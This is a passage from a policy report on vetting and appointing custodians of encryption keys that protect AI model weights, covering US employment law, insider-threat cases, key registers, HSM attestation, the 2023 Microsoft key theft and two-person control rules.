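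The revision is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. The March text already called private vetting "inherently limited" and suggested that companies might need the government. It also called the five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of clearances, as the June version of the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* page still does. But the revision describes vetting at the highest levels as an area of active research, so a developer that copies the SenL framework today is adopting a method its designers have not finished.

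The revised guidance also begins with people who have unescorted access to Weight Enclaves. A company could read that sentence as excluding the custodians of encryptors and certificate authorities for the links between sites, because that equipment may be outside the enclaves. The company should include them anyway, for the same reason that the draft pays special attention to the keys protecting valuable models.

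### What a private employer may ask

A private company can legally do much of what the SF-86 process involves if it follows the right steps. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports bought from a screening firm. Under 15 U.S.C. 1681b, the company must tell the candidate in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get his written permission. Before rejecting him because of the report, it must give him a copy and a summary of his rights. If the firm interviews neighbors or colleagues about his character, 15 U.S.C. 1681d lets him ask about the nature and scope of the inquiry.

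Background reports normally leave out most civil suits and arrests more than seven years old, but 15 U.S.C. 1681c lifts that limit for jobs that pay $75,000 or more, which covers practically every custodian at an AI developer. The company can require a report as a condition of the job and turn down an applicant who refuses to consent.

Government agencies can polygraph their own staff, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids most private employers to require or even suggest a test (29 U.S.C. 2002). Under the exemptions in 29 U.S.C. 2006, the federal government may test employees of certain defense and intelligence contractors. Firms whose main business is supplying guards, armored cars or alarm systems may also test applicants for certain protective jobs, including jobs protecting proprietary information. A developer is not such a firm, so it cannot test its own custodians, though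 the company that guards its data center might be able to test applicants for guard jobs.

A developer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as one from theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to what was lost, and the developer must reasonably suspect him and explain why in writing. Under 29 U.S.C. 2007, the developer cannot dismiss him solely because of the result or his refusal. These conditions rule out routine screening, though a suspicious signature in an HSM log might justify a request.

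Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (42 U.S.C. 12112), a company cannot ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before making a job offer. It can do so between the offer and the first day of work, provided it treats everyone entering that kind of job alike. After that, it needs a job-related reason. Sending every applicant a questionnaire that copied the SF-86's mental-health section would break the pre-offer rule.

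California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, adds further restrictions. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, at Civil Code 1786.18, keeps most convictions more than seven years old out of screening firms' reports, with no exception for high salaries. Government Code 12952 bars employers of five or more people from asking about convictions before a conditional offer and requires them to assess each case individually. Labor Code 1024.5 restricts the use of credit reports but has an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which should cover custodians.

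The California Consumer Privacy Act also protects employees. Under Civil Code 1798.100, a company must tell them what personal information it collects and why, and may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for that purpose. Detailed monitoring of eight custodians is easier to defend under that test than monitoring 5,000 people the same way.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (740 ILCS 14/15) requires written notice and a signed release before a private company collects fingerprints, iris scans or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless one. A developer with a data center in Illinois can use an iris scanner at the HSM room only if every custodian, guard and visiting technician signs a release before using it.

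The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* page lists monitoring under the California and Illinois laws as unresolved. The problem looks manageable for a small group of custodians with good paperwork. The unresolved part is mostly whether a company can closely monitor everyone.

### Workers hired under false identities

All of these checks assume that applicants are who they claim to be. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews with more than 20 industry and government experts, describes how North Korean operatives have obtained US technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps the company laptops running so that the workers seem to be in the country.

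KnowBe4, a security training firm, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean IT worker. He had used a real American's stolen identity and an altered stock photograph, and he passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 detected him when his new laptop began loading malware. In July 2025, a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to 102 months in prison. The Justice Department said her scheme had placed North Korean workers at 309 US companies.

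The KnowBe4 background check returned a clean record, but the record belonged to someone else. More checks of the same kind would have returned the same result.

An in-person meeting is a much better defense against this trick. A developer can require custodians to appear with original documents, meet their future coworkers, and collect their credentials by hand. It can also call former managers through the old employer's main number rather than one the applicant supplied. Custodians have to be physically present at an HSM or a safe anyway, so there is little reason for the job to be fully remote.

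People working under their real names are harder to stop. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. He pleaded not guilty on November 6.

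If the allegations are true, a check when he was hired might have found nothing wrong. A duty to report foreign contacts, such as the one at SenL-3, would have applied to the royal's approach, but a person with something to hide can choose not to report it. The government has the same difficulty with self-reporting, but it may hear about the contact from another source.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

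Congress has allowed some private employers to go further for unclassified work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plant operators to vet anyone who enters the protected parts of a plant without an escort. Its rule, 10 CFR 73.56, also covers people who never go inside but can affect the plant's safety or security electronically, including remotely. A network administrator at a nuclear plant is in much the same position as an HSM administrator at an AI developer.

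The operator checks the person's identity, employment, credit and references, and arranges a psychological assessment. Trained colleagues watch for changes in behavior, and the person must report arrests. A reviewing official chosen by the operator decides whether to approve the person. The operator updates criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for some critical jobs.

A nuclear plant operator can get an FBI criminal record check that an AI developer cannot. Under section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2169, the operator sends fingerprints to the NRC, the FBI searches its criminal records, and the result goes back to the operator. The FBI generally searches its records for private employers only where a statute provides for it, and no statute does so for AI developers' custodians. Buying electricity from a nuclear plant doesn't bring a developer under section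 149.

This route cannot cover a developer's custodians now, but it is the best legal model for a system that could. It leaves hiring decisions with the company, works without classified information and has operated for decades. To extend it to custodians, Congress would need to name the positions covered, choose an agency to handle the fingerprints and protect applicants who contest a result. An FBI criminal check would still reveal little about foreign intelligence ties. Meanwhile, a developer can copy two of its practices within the limits of state law: observation by trained colleagues and a duty to report arrests.

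Grid operators have a lighter system. Under the Federal Power Act, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets mandatory standards for the companies that run the grid. Its standard CIP-004 requires a personnel risk assessment before someone gets electronic or unescorted physical access to important control systems. The operator confirms the person's identity and checks seven years of criminal history, including every place the person lived for six months or more. It repeats the assessment at least every seven years and removes access within 24 hours of a dismissal.

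A developer's custodians fall outside this standard unless they also work on covered grid systems. Some developers are building their own power plants, and the staff who run those may be covered. A company can still adopt the same checks for its custodians, though a competent security department probably exceeds them already. The 24-hour limit is the part most worth copying, because an outside reviewer can measure whether the company meets it.

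### Clearances for private-sector partners

The Department of Homeland Security already offers security clearances to some private-sector staff, and this clearance route has the fewest new legal obstacles. The program, governed by 32 CFR 117.22, is for companies that run critical infrastructure and does not require a procurement contract. Information technology is one of the government's critical-infrastructure sectors, so a senior security officer at an AI developer may be eligible if the department decides that the officer needs classified information.

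This kind of clearance could cover one or two custodians by coincidence, but a developer cannot use it as a vetting service. It exists to let a person receive government secrets, and the department chooses whom to brief. An HSM administrator who approves certificates has no obvious need for intelligence reports. If a developer's head of security gets a clearance this way, the government will investigate him and keep checking him, which is useful because he supervises the custodians. However, the clearance gives him no right to look up their names in classified files.

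Hiring people who already hold clearances does not solve the problem either. In November, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies. Former officers know how foreign services approach their targets and what makes a good interview, but they no longer have access to the government's databases. Their old background investigations are some evidence of good character, though that evidence gets weaker each year after continuous vetting stops.

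### Proposals for government help

Gekker and colleagues ask the government to adapt its background checks for people with sensitive jobs at AI developers. One version of the proposal would extend the clearance process to AI researchers. The other would run selected parts of an investigation, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Participants ranked the overall proposal tenth among the most cost-effective priorities, but it was not among the ten most important.

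The second version fits custodians better because they need no classified information, and the company needs only an answer to the question it cannot research itself. Capacity would hardly be an obstacle, since eight people at each of a dozen developers would require 96 checks, and the government counted 33,989 High-tier cases in one quarter of 2025.

If the FBI tells a company that it has "concerns" about an engineer, it may be unable to explain why without exposing a source, and the engineer may lose his job without seeing the evidence. If it reports no concerns, the company may relax about someone the FBI has never come across. A workable law would need to allow an appeal to someone who can read the file, and to require the company to do its own checks even when the FBI reports no concerns.

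The same paper discusses section 1627 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, a proposal on security requirements for AI companies that contract with the Defense Department. Gekker and colleagues list open questions about who would designate the companies and how the rules would be enforced. A requirement tied to defense contracts might cover staff on a contracted project, but it would not cover the custodians of a developer's purely commercial network.

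*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, written by Nevo and published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a national program to reach SL5 that would need, among other things, personnel security. The program is still only a proposal, so custodians cannot apply to it. ClearanceJobs, a site for cleared workers, interpreted provisions of an Intelligence Authorization Act as a sign that AI security and clearance policy were converging. The provisions direct the Director of National Intelligence to engage with AI developers, which is much less than opening clearance investigations on their employees.

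### Whether clearances would stop a spy

Opponents of relying on private vetting argue that an adversary as strong as the one in the SL5 draft can give an agent a real degree, jobs and references, or avoid contact with him until he has the job. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

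The same paper would count a low number of flagged people, together with thorough vetting and strong deterrence, as evidence that the risk is small. A low number should carry little weight by itself, since a company that barely looks will flag almost nobody.

Government vetting has also failed repeatedly. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her in 1985, and she kept her access until 2001. John Walker, who sold the Navy's keys to the Soviet Union, also held a clearance. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents online until his arrest in 2023.

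These cases show that a clearance does not guarantee trustworthiness. They do not measure how well clearances work overall, because nobody can count the agents whom investigations deterred or screened out.

This made-up example illustrates how better records might help. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an agent, and private checks flag 40 percent of agents and 5 percent of honest people. If the company rejects everyone flagged, the share of agents among the remaining applicants falls from 0.1 percent to about 0.063 percent. If access to state files lets the company flag 80 percent of agents, that share falls to about 0.021 percent, a third as large. In both cases, the company rejects about 50 honest people for every 1,000 applicants.

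The example understates the danger in one way. A state that wants a developer's authority keys would send its agents toward those jobs or approach the eight people who already hold them, so the starting rate of agents may be much higher among custodians than among other staff. Thiergart and colleagues respond to the limits of private vetting by requiring two authorized people for critical operations. This seems right whichever government route becomes available, because better vetting only makes it less likely that one of the two is an agent, while the second person limits what an agent can do.

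### Foreign nationals as custodians

Requiring clearances would also exclude many of the people who now run these systems. Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. In rare cases the government can give a non-citizen a limited authorization, but that does not cover COMSEC information. If developers adopted the government's rule for their own custodians, green-card and visa holders would lose those jobs.

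A citizens-only rule for key custodians would probably be illegal for a private developer. Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers cannot reject refugees, people granted asylum and many green-card holders because they are not citizens. The statute makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship, but guarding a company's own keys normally involves none of these. It does not protect people on temporary work visas in the same way, although some courts have read 42 U.S.C. 1981 as barring private employers from discriminating against non-citizens generally.

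Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2, bars employment discrimination by national origin and protects visa holders too. A company therefore cannot reject an engineer because he was born in China, whether or not he is now an American citizen, or give Chinese-born applicants a harder interview.

Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that risk-based vetting would let US developers keep recruiting foreign researchers while protecting national security. For custodians, this means asking every candidate about specific ways someone could put pressure on them. The panel could ask whether a foreign government employs a close relative, whether the candidate owes money to someone abroad, and whether anyone has asked about the candidate's work. An American with a business partner in Moscow might raise more concern than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives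 in California.

Even a neutral vetting rule can exclude one group more than another. A rule that a custodian must have ten years of records that the company can verify would affect recent immigrants most, so the company should be able to show why the job needs it. It might accept a shorter period with more interviews, or hire a reputable firm to check records in the candidate's previous country. In some countries, though, the authorities who hold the records may be the ones the company is worried about.

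Offices abroad are subject to different vetting rules. Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows private companies to process criminal records only where EU or national law authorizes it, and the United Kingdom has kept a similar rule. The Task Force has not yet settled on a standard for treating a background check in London as equivalent to one in San Francisco. Until it does, a developer could keep both authority HSMs at sites where it can vet people thoroughly and limit staff elsewhere to looking after the encryptors in their own building.

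## Appointing custodians and keeping a register of keys

Once a developer has vetted the people it will trust with its keys, it still has to make named people answerable for particular keys and keep a register that someone else can check. The government's procedures for both are easy to copy, but a register of electronic keys proves less than a register of sealed canisters, so the developer also needs other evidence.

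### The appointment letter

The Naval Communications Security Material System's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (2015) requires a separate appointment letter for each person, signed by the current commanding officer. The command keeps the letter for at least two years after the person leaves the post, and a new commanding officer has 60 days to update the letters. Defense Department inspectors also check for these letters. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), which copies one item from their checklist, rates a missing appointment as a low-severity finding, while its *COMSEC Training* (2026) rates missing training as medium. That order seems right, because a trained custodian without a letter probably does less damage than an appointed one who doesn't know the procedures.

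A developer's appointment letter can fit on one page. It should name the custodian, the alternate, the keys, the start date and the person to call if something is missing. It should also list what the custodian may not do, such as log in to an encryptor. Unified Compliance, a catalogue of compliance requirements, includes a requirement that custodians sign both the company's key policy and a statement of their own duties. The statement is more useful in a dispute because the custodian can't claim to have thought the job was clerical.

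The Navy's handbook advises commanding officers to choose custodians for aptitude, attention to detail and experience, not rank, and to start newcomers as alternates. Temporary staff cannot serve, and a civilian custodian's job description must make the role full-time. A developer with 42 keys has far too little work for a full-time custodian, so the role may well go to a busy engineer as a fourth or fifth duty. Someone in the security or compliance team with a fixed day a week for it would be a better choice.

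If the five-site example has one custodian for each certificate authority, each is responsible for 21 entries, one for the authority key and 20 for the device keys in the same encryption layer. The custodian for one layer should not be the alternate for the other, because one person could then open the safes that hold the backups of both authority keys.

### Keeping custodians away from the equipment

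A custodian who also runs the encryptors is checking his own work. CSF Tools' *CEK-02*, which reproduces guidance for cloud providers, advises that key managers have no access to the protected data or the cryptographic engine. For a developer, this means the custodian has no login on the encryptors and no administrator role on the HSM. The engineers have that access but cannot edit the register.

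Someone also has to read the logs. In the Navy's newer accounts, one person may be both the custodian and the administrator of the account's workstation, but nobody in either job may review the workstation's audit data. A company too small to fill every role can combine the same two jobs, but nobody who can make the HSM sign a certificate should review the record of what it has signed.

Private companies that run certificate authorities already work under rules like these. The security requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, include defined "trusted roles" and the removal of a departing employee's access within 24 hours. Federal rules for the systems that issue mobile driver's licenses, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, cite the Forum's requirements and require a documented procedure for appointing people to trusted roles and separation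 of duties between those roles. A developer could take its role definitions from the Forum's requirements.

### How the payment-card industry does it

The longest-running private custodian program probably belongs to the payment-card industry. The card networks set up the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) for companies that handle card numbers. Under PCI DSS, a company must give as few custodians as necessary access to readable key parts, and each custodian must formally accept the responsibilities, on paper or electronically. If people handle a readable key by hand, no one person may know or control all of it. The company must replace a key at the end of its planned life and when someone who knew a readable part of it leaves.

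The Council's separate rules for protecting PINs go further. Each custodian and backup custodian signs a form giving the start date and duties, and a manager signs it too. Custodians who together hold enough parts to create a key must not all report directly to the same manager, with an allowance for very small organizations. This rule is worth copying, because a single manager could otherwise pressure them all. In the five-site example, the two HSM administrators for an authority would have different managers.

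Card networks enforce these rules by contract, through the banks that process card payments, without security clearances or a criminal statute. A merchant that ignores the rules risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. The industry's experience is therefore good evidence that commercial employees can do custody work under private rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules would stop a state, since the Council wrote them mainly to stop criminals. AI developers also have no indispensable business partner that insists on such rules, as merchants do in the card networks.

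### Training and handover

The Navy normally requires formal training before appointment. If that isn't possible, the new custodian completes an interim qualification and then has 90 days to finish the course, while an alternate has 180 days. The Defense Department's checklist allows a custodian six months. Every automated Navy account must have at least two formally trained managers at all times.

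A private developer has no such school. HSM makers teach people how to use their own products, but the company has to write the rest of the course itself. Before signing the letter, each new custodian could be tested by carrying out a full inventory, checking a backup and rehearsing the emergency replacement of a key while the current custodian watches. A company that follows the two-trained-people rule also needs a third candidate in training for each authority, because it falls below the minimum as soon as either person resigns.

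A Navy alternate may stand in for up to 60 days, after which the commanding officer must appoint a new custodian. Each change of custodian requires an inventory of everything in the account. A developer's handover could work like this:

1. The outgoing and incoming custodians go through the register together and confirm each entry by inspecting the device or querying it.
2. They open the safe and check the seal and serial number on every backup.
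3. Both sign the result and send it the same day to whoever keeps the second copy of the register.
4. The company changes the safe's combination and removes the outgoing custodian's access to the register.
5. Engineers replace every pre-shared key that the outgoing custodian could have read.

If the custodian leaves suddenly or is dismissed, the alternate can do the inventory with someone from internal audit. The authority keys and device keys can stay in service as long as they were generated inside their devices and the custodian never had a way to read them. Otherwise, the company would have to rebuild the authority whenever a custodian left.

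### Which standard requires a key register

Custodians need a list of the keys they are responsible for, and many organizations have none. The PKI Consortium's *Working Groups* page describes a maturity model for certificate systems in which a company at the "basic" level has assigned key-management roles but keeps no inventory. Companies have an inventory only at the next level.

The SL5 draft does not settle how companies should appoint custodians or keep a register of keys. One of its controls requires a company to sign authorized software "per SC-12". SC-12 is the control on establishing and managing keys in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue, but the draft has no SC-12 entry of its own. The omission may be deliberate, because Thiergart and colleagues describe the draft as a partial overlay on NIST's catalogue and expect companies to adopt most of the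 controls in existing high-security baselines as well. grokify's *SC*, a copy of NIST's baseline for high-impact systems, includes SC-12 and an enhancement on keeping information available when users lose their keys.

Under NIST's SC-12, each organization defines its own requirements for generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying keys, and an overlay is the natural place to do this. Thiergart and colleagues updated the standard in June 2026 but kept the version number 0.1. The update has 43 controls, the same number as in March, so it probably still lacks an SC-12 entry.

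Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.10*, a copy of guidance for US defense contractors, gives a simple example in which a company encrypts its computers, matches each key to its computer in a spreadsheet, and lets only the administrators who manage the computers open the spreadsheet. This is enough to find the key to a locked laptop, but it would be a poor design for link keys, because the people with access to the keys could also edit the record of them.

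### The register, field by field

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A name that the company never reuses, with a fingerprint of the key |
| Type | Authority key, device key, pre-shared key or backup |
| Device | Maker, model, serial number, firmware version and site |
| Holder | One named person who answers for the key today |
| Creation | Date, place and method of generation, and who was present |
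| Expiry | The date by which the company must replace the key, and who approved any extension |
| Status | Active, stored, suspended, retired, compromised or destroyed |
| Evidence of destruction | An erase report or proof of physical destruction, with the date and two signatures |

The register must never contain a key itself. A device key or authority key has a public half, so the register can list its fingerprint, which is a short hash of that half. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the device's certificate and compare it with the register, and it gives a thief nothing useful. Pre-shared keys have no public half, but MACsec gives each one its own non-secret name, which the register can list instead. The company should not record a hash of a pre-shared key that an engineer made up, because an attacker could try likely passwords until one produced the same hash.

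GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, distinguishes between owning, controlling and possessing a key. The company owns a device key, the encryptor possesses it, and the engineer with the administrator password controls it. The register should list the engineer who signed for the device as the holder, because a group such as the network team cannot sign for an encryptor or explain why one is missing.

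*Key Management Practice*, from the Estonian software company Cybernetica, is a fuller model. It lists the owner, main functions, lifetime and protection of each key in one of the company's products. A developer could add a functions column to its register, stating which links or devices each key is for.

The rows below come from the five-site example, with invented names and dates. In the identifier A-07-S2.1, A is the encryption layer, 07 is the link, S2 is the site and 1 means the first key issued for that position. Link 7 joins sites 2 and 5.

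| Identifier | Type | Device | Holder | Created | Expires | Status | Evidence of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA-A | Authority key | HSM 1, site 1 | K. Moore | 2026-03-02 | 2036-03-02 | Active | None |
| CA-A/b1 | Backup of CA-A | Backup HSM, safe at site 3 | K. Moore | 2026-03-02 | 2036-03-02 | Stored | None |
| CA-B | Authority key | HSM 2, site 2 | P. Hahn | 2026-03-03 | 2036-03-03 | Active | None |
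| A-07-S2.1 | Device key | Maker 1, no. 2207, site 2 | S. Dube | 2026-03-09 | 2027-03-09 | Active | None |
| B-07-S2.1 | Device key | Maker 2, no. 0518, site 2 | A. Wood | 2026-03-10 | 2027-03-10 | Active | None |
| A-07-S5.1 | Device key | Maker 1, no. 2214, site 5 | T. Brandt | 2026-03-09 | 2027-03-09 | Destroyed | Circuit board shredded 2026-08-14, two witnesses |
| A-07-S5.2 | Device key | Maker 1, no. 2231, site 5 | T. Brandt | 2026-08-14 | 2027-08-14 | Active | None |

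Encryptor 2214 failed in August. A failed device cannot produce an erase report, and its key may survive in a memory chip, so the board was shredded by a contractor in front of two witnesses rather than returned to the maker under warranty.

The full register has 42 active keys. If each authority key has two backups, the custodians also have four backup entries to check, for a total of 46. Replacing the device keys annually adds 40 rows a year, so after five years the register would also hold 200 old device keys. The company should keep those rows because they make it much easier to identify an old key that turns up on a disk.

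An intruder who reads a complete register learns where every device is and whom to bribe or threaten. The register should be kept on a system separate from the general corporate network, and only a few people should have access to it.

### Who keeps the second copy

The government's central office of record can catch a missing item partly because both the authority that shipped a canister and the account that received it report it to the office. If a developer's second copy is just a weekly download of the custodian's register, it will have the same omissions.

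The second record therefore needs its own sources. Purchasing can supply the serial numbers of the 40 encryptors delivered, the HSMs can list the certificates they have signed, and the encryptors can report the fingerprints of their own keys. A custodian who left out a device would then have to change several departments' records to hide the omission.

| Who keeps it | Strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
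| Internal audit | Knows the company and can walk into the server room | The chief executive can cut its budget or overrule it, and its staff may not understand HSMs |
| Parent company | Has real authority over the developer's management | Independent developers have no parent, and a parent may share the same administrators |
| Outside escrow agent | The custodian has no influence over it | It files what it receives and may never ask a question unless its contract requires one |
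| Append-only log | Nobody can quietly change an old entry | It preserves false entries as faithfully as true ones, and cannot notice one that nobody made |

A parent company is the closest match to the central office, because it has authority over the people it checks. Google DeepMind, for example, could use its parent, Alphabet. Escrow agents usually store software source code and release it to customers if the supplier fails. A developer should give an agent only the records, because a copy of the keys would create another place to steal them from.

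An append-only log is cheap and less familiar, so it is worth explaining how it works. The system computes a hash of the first entry. For every later entry, it combines the previous hash with the new text and hashes the result:

h₁ = H(entry 1), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If the custodian changes entry 17, h₁₇ changes, and so does every hash after it. An outsider who holds only the latest value, a string of 64 characters, can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches. But an administrator who controls the log can rebuild the whole chain around the altered entry, and nobody will know unless someone outside his control kept an earlier value.

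The best arrangement for an independent developer is probably to record the custodian's changes in an append-only log, send the latest hash to an outside firm every week, and have internal audit compare the log with the purchasing records and device reports. The outside firm does very little work, but the custodian can't rewrite an old entry without the firm's help.

### Counting keys does not reveal copies

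Like the government's books, a private register can balance while someone else holds a copy of a key. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that someone has removed a key from the safe and a 2 percent chance that someone has copied one instead. If a careful inventory then finds every key in place, the chance of a removal drops to zero, but the chance of a copy rises slightly, to about 2.04 percent (0.02 ÷ 0.98).

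An intact seal on a canister is evidence that nobody has read the key tape inside, so an inventory of sealed canisters can detect copying as well as removal, at least until an operator draws the first segment. A key in an ordinary file has no seal, so an inventory does not show whether someone has copied it. Australia's signals intelligence agency considers an undetected compromise the worst kind (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025), and copying a file is an easy way to cause one.

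An HSM restores something like the seal. Most HSMs follow a standard called PKCS #11, which attaches flags to each key. One flag marks a key as non-extractable, so the HSM will not release it in any form through the standard commands. Another records whether the key has ever been extractable, which exposes a key that an administrator generated as exportable, copied and then locked. A third shows whether the HSM generated the key. If an engineer instead created it on a laptop and imported it, a copy may still be on the laptop.

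Some HSMs offer attestation, so an auditor does not have to take the administrator's word for these flags. The device signs a statement of a key's properties using a secret that the manufacturer installed. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate to confirm that the key with this fingerprint was generated in a genuine device and cannot leave it. A developer should ask for the same feature when it buys encryptors. Weight Enclaves (Thiergart et al.) requires attestation for AI chips but not for the encryptors on the links.

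Usage logs cover misuse of a key that nobody has copied. In the example, each HSM signs about 20 device certificates a year. If it also signs a weekly list of canceled certificates, the total is about 72 signatures a year, few enough for a person to check every one against the register. The log has to include a hash of what the HSM signed, because if it showed only the time and the key, an unauthorized certificate could pass as one of the weekly lists.

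### What HSMs leave exposed

Backups are the largest gap, because HSM makers provide ways to copy even a "non-extractable" key to a second device of the same family. Anyone with the backup, a compatible HSM and the necessary cards or passwords can do this without changing the original key's flags. Backups therefore need their own rows in the register, sealed bags with serial numbers, and an inspection at every inventory. The old paper procedures work nearly as well for these few objects as they did for canisters.

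Administrators also remain a danger because the log records a bad signature only after it is made, and an impostor's encryptor may already be running by the time anyone reads the entry. Requiring several people to approve each signature prevents more misuse than the log can.

Firmware is the hardest part to check, since the flags, the attestation and the log all depend on it. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, security researchers at the hardware-wallet company Ledger, showed that flaws in one maker's HSM let them extract its secrets remotely and install altered firmware. In 2017, other researchers found that a chip maker's code generated weak RSA keys, so an attacker could work out some private keys from the public keys alone. No count, flag or log inside the device would have shown either kind of theft. But a company that records model and firmware version in its register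 can list every affected key within minutes of a warning.

### The stolen Microsoft key

These weaknesses combined in a key theft at Microsoft. In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the tokens that email servers accept as proof that a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board was a US panel of government officials and private experts.

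Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed because it had difficulty strengthening its systems for consumer keys. It had also stopped rotating those keys after the manual process caused a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old ones. The key therefore still worked 26 months after its planned retirement. It was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw, Microsoft's systems also accepted it for business and government email.

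An inventory would not have found the theft, because Microsoft still had its key. The company learned of suspicious activity from a customer, the State Department, which reported it on June 16. The department had written its own alert using a detailed access log that came only with a more expensive license. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices and did not discover the forged tokens until June 26.

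Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key during its creation to a secret quantum computer. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report nine months later, the company still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and corrected it only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

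The State Department's alert suggests a check that a developer can run on its own links. If a thief signs a false certificate with a copied authority key in his own equipment, the company's HSM log will not record it. But the encryptor at the other end of the link receives the certificate and can record its fingerprint. Comparing these fingerprints with the register every day would reveal any certificate the company did not issue, but would miss a thief with a copied device key, because he can present the genuine certificate.

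Microsoft knew it had missed its own deadline for the 2016 key, but nothing forced it to make a decision. An expiry date in a register would have flagged the key without forcing one either. A developer could require someone outside the network team to sign each extension, limit extensions to 90 days, and report any further extension to the board. It should also practice replacing keys on one link at a time, because a company that has had an outage from replacing a key will be tempted to put off the next replacement.

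Retiring an authority key takes more than erasing it from the HSM, since a stolen copy keeps working as long as any device accepts it. In the five-site example, 20 encryptors trust each authority. The engineers have to install the new authority's certificate on all 20, then issue new device certificates, then remove the old authority from each encryptor's list. The evidence of destruction for that key's row in the register should therefore include a configuration report from each of the 20 encryptors, the erase report from the HSM, and proof that the company has destroyed every backup.

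## Requiring two people for key operations

If an HSM requires a second person's approval to sign a certificate, a corrupt administrator must first recruit or deceive a colleague. Three different rules are called two-person control, and each stops a different kind of theft.

Two-person integrity is the COMSEC rule that nobody may be alone with certain keys. The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) also requires both people to know the procedures well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, so a guard who cannot tell a routine signature from a key backup does not qualify.

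Under dual authorization, a system runs a command only after two authorized people approve it, and they can be in different cities. Split knowledge means dividing a key into parts so that no one person holds enough to rebuild it.

| Rule | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person integrity | One person copying or removing a key that he can reach | Two people who cooperate, or an intruder who logs in remotely |
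| Dual authorization | One person, or one stolen login, running a dangerous command | A harmful command that the second person does not recognize |
| Split knowledge | One person rebuilding a key from the part he holds | Anyone who can read the key when the parts come together |

The right rule depends on the form of the key. Dual authorization suits an authority key in an HSM, because nobody can physically handle the key. Two-person integrity suits a pre-shared key that an engineer carries on a memory stick. Split knowledge is most useful for backups of the authority keys, which have to leave the HSM in some form.

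### Two locks and two teams

Two-person integrity involves a lot of work, as the Air Force's rules for Top Secret keys show. Users had to keep the keys behind two combination locks that no one person could open. The unit kept a written list of who knew each combination and a separate check sheet for each lock. US Army units in Europe labeled the two teams "red" and "blue", according to USAREUR's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Custodian Guide* (1997). They could also use one electronic lock that opened only if two people entered their combinations within 40 seconds.

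Two people also had to be present when anyone collected, moved, loaded or destroyed such a key. The main exception was a key still sealed in NSA's tamper-evident packaging, which one cleared person could carry, but a second had to inspect the package on arrival and record the inspection.

Once the key was in a machine, the Air Force sometimes accepted a weaker arrangement called a no-lone zone, in which two people had to be in the area but did not both have to handle the equipment. The stricter rule applied again whenever they loaded a key. *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, also calls for two locking devices and a physical barrier on the equipment itself. A developer can do the same with two different locks on each encryptor cabinet.

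The two people also take inventory together. At a Navy watch station, the incoming supervisor and a witness check every key at each change of watch, and both sign the sheet. A missing item should therefore be noticed within one watch, while the people who last had it are still easy to find.

Air Force units changed the combinations at least once a year and whenever someone who knew one lost access. They also kept a central record of all the combinations for emergencies, with each in its own envelope in a secure container. Anyone who can open that container can get both combinations, so a developer should keep the two envelopes in different safes controlled by different teams.

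These manuals date from the 1990s, but the U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020), on COMSEC operations, still has a section on two-person integrity. A looser rule covers Top Secret material in general. According to *Security Checks*, another Navy training text, one person may be alone with the material briefly during working hours, and the two people need not have equal access. A company that claims a "two-person rule" could mean either version, so a reviewer should ask which one it means.

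### The Walker spy ring

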